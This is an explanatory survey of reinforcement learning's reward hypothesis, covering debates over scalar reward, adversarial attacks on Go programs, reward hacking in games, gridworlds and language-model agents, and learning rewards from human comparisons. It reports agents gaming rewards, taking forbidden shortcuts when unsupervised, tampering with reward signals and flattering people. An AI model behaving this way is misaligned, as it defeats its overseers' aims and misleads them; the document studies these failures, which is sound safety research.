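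Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward may produce intelligence but deny that a single number is sufficient. They argue that animals and useful machines have several conflicting objectives, and that adding them together with fixed weights can rule out the best compromise. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the third scores 4 for both. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on care, the third plan always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no weights select the third plan.

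A designer could instead reward the robot at the end for the lower of its two scores, and the balanced plan would win by 4 to 0. The example is therefore stronger evidence against weighted sums than against single-number rewards. Strict priorities, such as a rule that no gain in speed can justify any loss of care, better support Vamplew and colleagues' argument. In general, no single number can represent such a rule, because the rule violates continuity.

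Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with one reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes, whereas an agent that tracks each objective separately can change its priorities almost at once. They concede that one reward is enough for learning, imitation and some use of language, but they don't think it is enough for language as people use it. Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent might develop separate internal objectives that serve one external reward, as animals did under natural selection. Vamplew and colleagues consider this possible but think it more practical to build the objectives in.

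Their other objection is about safety. The pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. Silver and colleagues present the pebble example as good news without discussing the danger, and they do not say what reward would produce an AGI that people would want.

The technical objections show that a single number cannot express every goal, but an agent that cannot represent strict priorities could still be dangerous or very capable. The reward hypothesis has become less secure even within DeepMind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which has two DeepMind researchers among its three authors, lists it as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field.

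### Computing power against built-in knowledge

Go was a good test of whether general methods do better than human expertise, because people had tried so hard to program that expertise. Silver described the Go programs of 2000 in *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A million-dollar prize for a program of professional strength had just expired, and a nine-year-old had beaten the best program after giving it nine free moves. He concluded that adding human knowledge to a system makes it more brittle, and that a program would have to learn for itself to get beyond human play.

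OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown by a factor of more than 300,000 between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a factor of 7. OpenAI called computing power a key component of progress and argued that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the time.

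OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which accompanies the analysis, comes with a warning that large amounts of computation sometimes only expose an algorithm's weaknesses. The analysis also measures the computation used by the systems rather than their performance. If the main results of those years needed 300,000 times as much computation, each doubling may have improved performance only a little.

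Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the largest experiments would soon become unaffordable at that rate of growth. According to *on ai and compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel was pessimistic about the implications largely because the trend would soon end. The post asks in reply what would happen if AI systems had more computing power than a human brain by then. Growth soon slowed. Lyzhov (2021) found that GPT-3, the model that used the most computation in 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much to train as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The old trend would have implied a factor of several hundred.

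Sutton gave the premise its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that draws on 70 years of AI research. He describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the problem, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes theirs. He finds the lesson bitter because researchers keep having to relearn it. Sutton thinks two methods can use unlimited computation, search and learning, and AlphaZero combines them.

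The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. In computer vision, for example, people designed the structure of the successful networks to process an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training data and adjust the design for each problem.

Gary Marcus had warned that AlphaGo Zero might depend on its programmers' knowledge of games, and he made a similar argument about its successor, AlphaZero. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he objected to DeepMind's description of the program as starting from a blank slate. DeepMind had built in tree search and the network's convolutional structure, so AlphaZero did not learn them from data. Marcus thought a general AI would need much more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects,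 places and causes.

Defenders of AlphaZero can point out that the programs kept getting stronger as DeepMind removed knowledge from them. Tree search is also useful for many problems besides Go, so it is closer to a general method than to knowledge about one game.

Marcus is still right that people designed much of AlphaZero. A better layer design, for example, had made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. Sutton mainly opposes building in facts about a subject, such as which openings are good, and the Go programs support him on that. They are weaker evidence against the kind of structure Marcus has in mind, since a Go program doesn't need a concept of cause or of a solid object.

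### How much an agent can learn from reward

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected to relying on reward. In talks in 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning (learning to predict the world from observation, without labels or rewards). Supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top.

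LeCun based this on how much information each kind of learning provides. A reward gives the system a few bits for some of its experiences. A human label gives between 10 and 10,000 bits per example, while predicting the next frames of a video gives millions. He thought that occasional rewards could not provide enough information to set the millions of parameters in a large network.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it does not refute this, because it did not learn from game results alone. Those results contained at most one bit per game, or about 0.6 megabytes over the 4.9 million games of its three-day run, roughly the plain text of a novel. It also learned from its search, which relied on the exact rules of the game. A robot with no exact model of its surroundings would have to manage without that help or learn a model by prediction, as LeCun recommended.

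RL researchers had other answers. DeepMind's UNREAL agent (2016) learned to predict rewards and control what appeared on the screen, as well as to maximise its score, and it learned about ten times faster in the Labyrinth maze game. In a 2017 talk, Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, showed a cake covered in cherries while presenting a method that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. A robot that pushes a puck to the wrong place can still learn how to push a puck to that place.

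Silver and colleagues address the question of whether reward is "too impoverished". They say that an agent can also learn from other signals, including its own predictions of what it will observe, as long as this helps it get more reward later. This is a reasonable defence of reward as the goal of learning, but they also concede much of LeCun's point, since most of the agent's knowledge could then come from prediction.

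"Reward Is Enough" argues that learning from recorded data alone is unlikely to produce general AI. Even a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts for itself can discover things nobody has recorded. The paper also argues that an agent cannot choose its actions by prediction alone. Neither argument shows that an agent has to begin with reward, and pretrained language models later began by predicting recorded text instead.

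Alex Irpan, then working on robot learning at Google, gave the practical objections in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He began with how much experience the agents need. Rainbow DQN, an improved version of DeepMind's Atari agent, reached the median human score after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, in games that most people pick up in a few minutes. DeepMind's 2015 version hadn't reached that level after 200 million frames.

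Irpan also found training unreliable. He ran the same program ten times on a simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started with. Three runs failed. Such failures were hard to diagnose because they could come from a bug, a bad setting or bad luck. When people asked Irpan whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

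OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which appeared after Irpan's essay, showed that the method could handle much harder tasks than the pendulum. They did little to answer the complaint that it needs too much experience, since OpenAI Five needed thousands of years of play and AlphaStar began by imitating people. Irpan expected progress, as the "yet" in his title suggests.

### From the simulator to somewhere else

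If an agent needs thousands of years of practice, it will have to practise in a simulator and then apply the skill in the real world. OpenAI's robotic hand was an encouraging example, since it turned a real block after training only in simulation. OpenAI had varied the simulated friction, masses and lighting so widely that reality resembled one more variation.

Silver and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation needs no special treatment, because an animal in a complex world meets a new tree every day, and occasionally a drought or an injury, so collecting reward over a lifetime already requires using old experience in new situations. This argument applies to agents that live in such a world, but an agent that plays the same game millions of times may need to generalise much less.

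Most tests of deep RL at the time could not show whether an agent had learned a general skill or memorized its levels, because researchers trained and tested agents on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes CoinRun, a game OpenAI made to distinguish the two. The agent has to run and jump past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far end of a level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test the agent on new ones of the same kind.

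Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level every time, about two million in all. All nine were then tested on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and even the agent with 16,000 did worse. A person who had learned to finish a few hundred such levels would have little trouble with a new one.

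Better network designs and standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images, narrowed the gap. The agent that always saw new levels also did well. CoinRun therefore supports the idea that enough variety in training produces a skill that works on new examples of the same kind. It provides much less evidence about how an agent would do in a different game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a serious weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Go programs encounter an immense variety of positions in self-play, which should have protected them from this problem. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

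The finished opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late, although a moderately good human player would have seen it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

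KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each:

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trap | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

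The defences often worked against the old attack, but the new opponents found new ones, mostly variations on the same trap. The repeated rounds resemble the training in AlphaStar's league. In the third result, a network that isn't limited to processing the board in small neighbourhoods, as KataGo's usual network is, had a similar weakness. That limitation therefore probably doesn't fully explain why KataGo overlooked a long ring of stones.

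The attacks on KataGo count against the premise even though KataGo remains superhuman against anyone who plays normally. An agent that leaves its simulator will encounter situations that were rare in training, some of them created by people who want it to fail, and KataGo failed in such a situation within the game it was trained on. One can object that the attacks are unfair because the opponent trained against a fixed program that could not adapt during the match, and that people have blind spots as well. This is a good defence of KataGo's strength at Go, but the premise also requires an agent to handle unfamiliar situations outside its simulator.

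### Drexler's alternative: many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the conclusion more than the premises. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a single general agent. He expected a growing collection of services, each with a specific task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Some would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything.

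Drexler thought it more natural for AI research to continue as it already works, with people building systems for particular purposes and automating the work step by step. In his picture, RL is a way to produce a service. A system trained on reward need not be an agent that pursues its own goals in the world, just as a chess program does not pursue goals outside the game.

The game programs arguably fit his account better than the account they inspired, because DeepMind had in effect built a service that makes game-playing services. AlphaZero's training method was general, but each network it produced could play only one game and stopped when the match was over.

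The usual reply is that agents will outcompete services. The writer Gwern Branwen had made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, which is slow and expensive, so its users have a reason to let it act on its own. Agents may also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute next. In his 2019 comments on Drexler's report, Richard Ngo was sympathetic to the idea that superhuman services would come first but expected general agents to follow.

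Another reply is that in deep learning, training one system on a whole task often works better than joining separately built parts. AlphaGo Zero benefited when DeepMind combined its policy and value networks. But both networks served the same game, so the result doesn't show whether one system for circuits and translation would be better than two. Drexler claimed only that people could get the benefits of general agents without building them, not that such agents were impossible. Whether people would hold back from building them is a question about economics and politics, which results from games can't answer.

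### Which premises the games supported

The matches supported the second premise most strongly. In Go, removing human examples and adding computation produced a stronger program. In Dota 2, an existing algorithm run at a much larger scale did what many researchers had thought would require new ideas. The matches partly supported the third premise. Reward was enough for AlphaZero, which could search using the exact rules of its games, but the video game programs also relied on intermediate goals or recordings of human play.

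The games did not test the first premise. The rules of Go already define a win, which can be scored as a number, and that definition stays the same however well a program plays. A Go program's success is therefore no evidence that people can write down what they want from a housekeeper or a company director.

The experiments that made headlines did not test the fourth premise. A test would have given a champion program an unfamiliar game and measured how much practice its earlier skill saved. OpenAI came closest when it adapted OpenAI Five to changes in Dota 2, but each time engineers had to modify the network and train it further. Even after several weeks of training with newly added heroes, the program played them well below the level at which it had beaten the world champions.

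## The reward function as the part that games supplied for free

The reward in Go follows directly from the rules, so it is always correct and takes almost no computation, even over millions of games. It also measures what the researchers wanted, a program that wins. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that getting points through a loophole can count as success on an Atari benchmark, because the researchers only want to know whether the algorithm can solve hard tasks.

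Unlike a game, tidying a room has no agreed score, because people disagree about what counts as tidy. A robot rewarded for an empty floor could do well by throwing away a phone along with the sweet wrappers. The owner could inspect the room after every attempt, but AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games for its first training run, and that many five-minute inspections would take about 47 years without a break. Advice can take even longer to judge. Someone who changes jobs on a program's recommendation may not know for years whether it was good, so the reward would have to come from something available sooner, such as how pleased the person seems at the end of the conversation, which the program could increase by flattering them.

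### How a proxy reward fails

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the real aim. It usually agrees with the aim on the behaviour its designer had in mind. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The policy that earns the most reward is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

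Suppose the robot has one hour in an office with ten messes and earns 1 point for each mess it cleans up. Finding and cleaning a mess takes four minutes. Dumping out its collected dust and sweeping it up again takes two minutes and also earns a point.

| What the robot does | Reward | Original messes left |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans three messes and stops | 3 | 7 |
| Cleans six messes and stops | 6 | 4 |
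| Cleans all ten messes and stops | 10 | 0 |
| Cleans all ten, then dumps and sweeps dust for 20 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| Cleans one, then dumps and sweeps dust for 56 minutes | 29 | 9 |

As long as the robot only cleans, more reward means a cleaner office, and a designer who had seen only this behavior would trust the reward. A learning algorithm that explores very little might never discover the dumping trick, but one that explores more widely finds that dumping earns points twice as fast. The policy with the highest reward leaves nine of the ten messes where they were. This is reward hacking, which Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming.

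The designer could subtract a point for every load of dust the robot tips out, but then the robot might knock soil out of a plant pot to have more to clean up. Rewarding it for seeing no mess doesn't work either, because it could close its eyes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) connects such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach an office cleaner uses may be a fair guide to how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

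Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in the reward function that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designer intended. They compare AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go experts and helped to win the game, with the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Both programs found something their designers hadn't thought of, but Go was the only case where a higher reward guaranteed that the discovery was useful.

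*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, examines when a proxy reward is completely safe, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, this almost never happens. Either the two rewards must rank all policies identically or one of them must be constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. The result shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never reach it. With a finite set of policies, useful safe proxies always exist.

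### The boat in CoastRunners

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (December 2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in its Universe collection. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

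The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Even a game doesn't always supply the right reward. OpenAI wanted an agent that would race, and the game's own score was a proxy for that.

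Points along the route work like the shaped reward that OpenAI later wrote for Dota 2, and RL researchers already knew a way to add such points without encouraging loops. It requires a measure $\Phi$ of progress in each situation. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a boat that goes from 30% to 40% of the way round earns 10 points and loses them if it turns back. A full circle in the lagoon therefore earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards without this form can change which policy is best. However, the method only helps an agent learn faster towards a reward that is already correct, such as one for crossing the finishing line in a race, and career advice has no comparable reward.

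OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. It also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. A third option it considered was training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer the usual goal of such games. This could also fail, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving a real road as equally unimportant.

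### Which safety problems assume a reward-trained agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared six months earlier, in June 2016. People at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it because they wanted safety problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. The paper illustrated five such problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Example | Connection with RL |
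|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster | Arises when a system acts on its surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Covers messes so that it can't see them | Arises when a system optimises a faulty objective, usually a reward |
| Scalable oversight | Throws out someone's phone because nobody can check every decision | Applies to other systems, but RL complicates it |
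| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens | Requires an agent that learns by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office methods on a factory floor | Applies to any learned system, but RL complicates it |

Amodei and colleagues write that some of the problems "only make sense in the context of RL", without specifying which. Safe exploration clearly depends on trial and error. Reward hacking can also occur outside RL. In one of their examples, an evolutionary program that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Still, the cleaning robot appears throughout the paper, and most of the proposed remedies change its reward or how it learns.

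The remedies show how hard it is to specify what one wants. A designer might penalise the robot for every change to the office other than cleaning. But if the penalty depends on how far the office is from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. The designer can avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

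Amodei and colleagues argue that designers' mistakes in specifying rewards have common causes, such as basing a reward on what a system can see instead of what is true, and that these causes will matter more as agents become more capable. They accept that fixing each mistake when somebody notices it often works for simple systems, where a bad result may mean only some lost revenue.

### Separating visible reward from hidden performance

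In most real tasks, nobody can calculate how far a proxy differs from the aim, because the aim has no formula. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, solved this by building grids of at most 10 by 10 cells and defining the aims themselves. The agent trains on a visible reward, while the researchers also calculate a performance score that it never sees. They call a task a specification problem if the reward and the performance score differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same.

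In one specification problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A box blocks the shortest path, and pushing it out of the way leaves it stuck in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this task and gives scores for two routes. The shortcut takes five steps and earns a visible reward of 45, but a hidden penalty of 10 reduces performance to 35. A longer route that leaves the box movable scores 43 on both reward and performance. An agent that maximises the visible reward therefore takes the shortcut, which earns 2 more points of reward but scores 8 points lower on performance.

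Another task is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent should go round the track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns 3 points every two steps, minus 2 for the steps, for a total of 50 points over a 100-step episode. Leike and colleagues note that driving round properly earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the intended behaviour. In a third task, the agent should water tomatoes and earns reward for every plant that looks watered, but it can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered.

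Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. On all three of these tasks, both agents earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. They also learned to take a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor who would punish them for it was absent.

One can call these tests unfair, since an agent can't know that the bucket is a trick and not, say, a sprinkler system. Leike and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what unrestricted maximisation of a faulty reward leads to. This is reasonable, but it makes the results more a demonstration than a discovery, because the researchers built the loopholes and neither algorithm had any means of avoiding them.

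Leike and colleagues concluded that specification problems, in which the reward itself is faulty, should probably have a higher priority in safety research. An agent that falls into lava when its surroundings change loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it.

The same failures occur in language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and used RL to train models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the boat race, the visible reward of the two largest models rose to about 22, but their hidden performance ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models had shown no such gap before training. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on the first rewarding trick they found and never tried a full lap, so a model can hack a reward without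 searching thoroughly. But a much larger reasoning model with no training on the task completed laps without being told the goal. It apparently worked out the intended task from the layout, which an agent trained from scratch could hardly do.

### Safety as the problem of choosing the reward

Many safety researchers concluded from such cases that if advanced AI was going to be a reward-trained agent, much of the work of making it safe lay in giving it the right reward, because better training would make it better at increasing whatever number it received. Leike and colleagues wrote that the specification problem would disappear if researchers could train a predictor that matched the hidden performance score.

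This would still leave the problems of dangerous exploration and unfamiliar situations. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent acting in the real world might tamper with the computer that stores its reward, or influence people to make them easier to please. The conclusion also assumes that an agent trained on the right reward would have the right aims, which is a separate question.

The worry is much older than AlphaGo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated misspecified goals as a central danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also argued that an RL agent that understood the world well enough would probably seize control of its own reward signal.

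In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook with the vacuum robot, explained why a small omission from an objective can have large consequences. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a car whose only objective is to arrive sooner would subject its passengers to any amount of discomfort to save one second. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

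### Inferring the reward from what people do

Russell had already worked on a possible remedy, publishing *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with Andrew Ng in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that somebody's behaviour would maximise, whereas RL starts with the reward and looks for the behaviour.

Driving is a natural use for inverse reinforcement learning, because drivers balance speed, safety and comfort but would struggle to say how much each counts. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a driver regularly stays behind a slow lorry when the gap for overtaking is small, the program can infer that distance from other cars has a large weight.

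IRL requires a person who can do the task well, and it treats what that person does as optimal or nearly so. A program that assumes a driver's choices are always optimal will count a wrong turn as evidence that the driver wanted to go that way. Some later versions assume only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Many rewards also fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The designer therefore needs another rule for choosing between the candidates.

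Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, identified two more flaws in 2016. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. Making the robot's objective the person's reward easily fixes this. The second is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should also show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

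The proposed alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so both can gain more reward if the human teaches it to the robot.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

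Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. If all such values are equally likely, their average is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the human raises the total to 51.

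Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In the expert demonstration, the human steered straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach, in which the human steered it through several good areas.

CIRL requires the human to know the reward function and to choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot must also interpret these actions as the human intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both sides to follow a coordinated plan is infeasible, although it might help in training people to teach better. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation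 exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human act rationally. But their method still requires the human to have full information, including the reward function, and people who can recognise a tidy room may have no such function in mind.

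## Learning a reward from human comparisons: the 2017 experiment

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even if they can't do the task themselves or write a reward for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017) to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge an agent's behaviour. They then trained the agent on the network's predictions instead of a hand-written reward. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg).

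"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" begins by noting that RL had recently succeeded on large problems where the reward was well specified. It cites DeepMind's Atari agents and the original AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all came later, so they cannot have prompted the experiment.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend RL to tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to compute the right reward from the robot's sensors. Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone to demonstrate the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. A person could instead score everything the agent does, but deep RL can take thousands of hours of experience. The researchers needed to cut this feedback by several orders of magnitude, and they wanted people without technical training to be able to give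 it.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. The human therefore doesn't have to plan demonstrations that will teach the robot well.

### Earlier programs that learned from people's judgements

Researchers had been training programs on human judgements for about a decade. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches a program play Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and chooses the action it predicts will get the most approval. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

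TAMER doesn't add up future rewards as RL does. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. They also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same behaviour earns less approval later.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) replaced signals of approval with rankings. They had robot swarms in mind, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward each robot should get. The program demonstrates a complete run, and an expert judges whether it is better than the best run so far. The program uses these rankings to learn a score for runs, a weighted sum of the time spent in different kinds of situation. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small simulated problems,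 driving a car up a mountain and choosing a cancer treatment.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* described a method that asked an expert to compare pairs of short excerpts from runs, which are easier to judge than whole runs. Both excerpts had to begin in the same situation, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any situation. The expert was a program that had access to a good policy and preferred whichever excerpt was closer to it.

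Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they follow Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking questions. Their contribution was scale. Akrour's group had worked on problems with at most four degrees of freedom and used rewards that were linear in hand-chosen features. The 2017 experiment used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games seen as images. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

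A person who cannot do a task well may still be able to judge how well it is done. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of TAMER that used a deep network, in which the agent outperformed the people who had trained it.

### Acting, comparing and refitting at the same time

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes simultaneously. In the first, the policy acts in the game or simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and asks a person to compare them. In the third, the program adjusts the reward model to fit people's answers. The first process then uses the updated reward model, so the policy changes and people compare clips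 of the new behaviour.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs the person could not compare. On average, contractors took three to five seconds to answer.

The contractors received instructions for each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For the Atari games, they first played for five minutes, because it is hard to work out what a game is about from short clips. They were told to ignore how the agent had got into a situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

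The contractors were therefore passing on a goal that the researchers already knew. This let the researchers measure success by comparing the trained agent's score on the hidden, true reward with the score of an agent trained on that reward directly. As a result, the tests show whether comparisons can convey a clear goal, but provide little evidence about what happens when people are unsure what they want.

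Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that might have revealed the goal. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games. In many simulators, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn something about the task from this even without a reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

### Fitting the reward model

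The reward model gives a predicted reward $\hat r$ to each observation $o$ and action $a$. To turn these into a prediction about a comparison, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

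This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. It works like an Elo rating, except that a difference in summed reward predicts how often people will choose one clip over another. Researchers later used the same model for RLHF on text.

Training chooses the reward model that makes the following loss as small as possible:

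$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( m_1 \log p_1 + m_2 \log p_2 \right)$$

The sum runs over the recorded comparisons. For each one, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted probabilities that the person prefers the first or the second clip, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ record the person's answer. If the person preferred the first clip, $m_1$ is 1 and $m_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.731$ that a person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss is $-\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If the person prefers the second, the loss is about 1.313, and training adjusts the predictions more. In either case, training raises the predicted rewards for the preferred clip and lowers them for the other.

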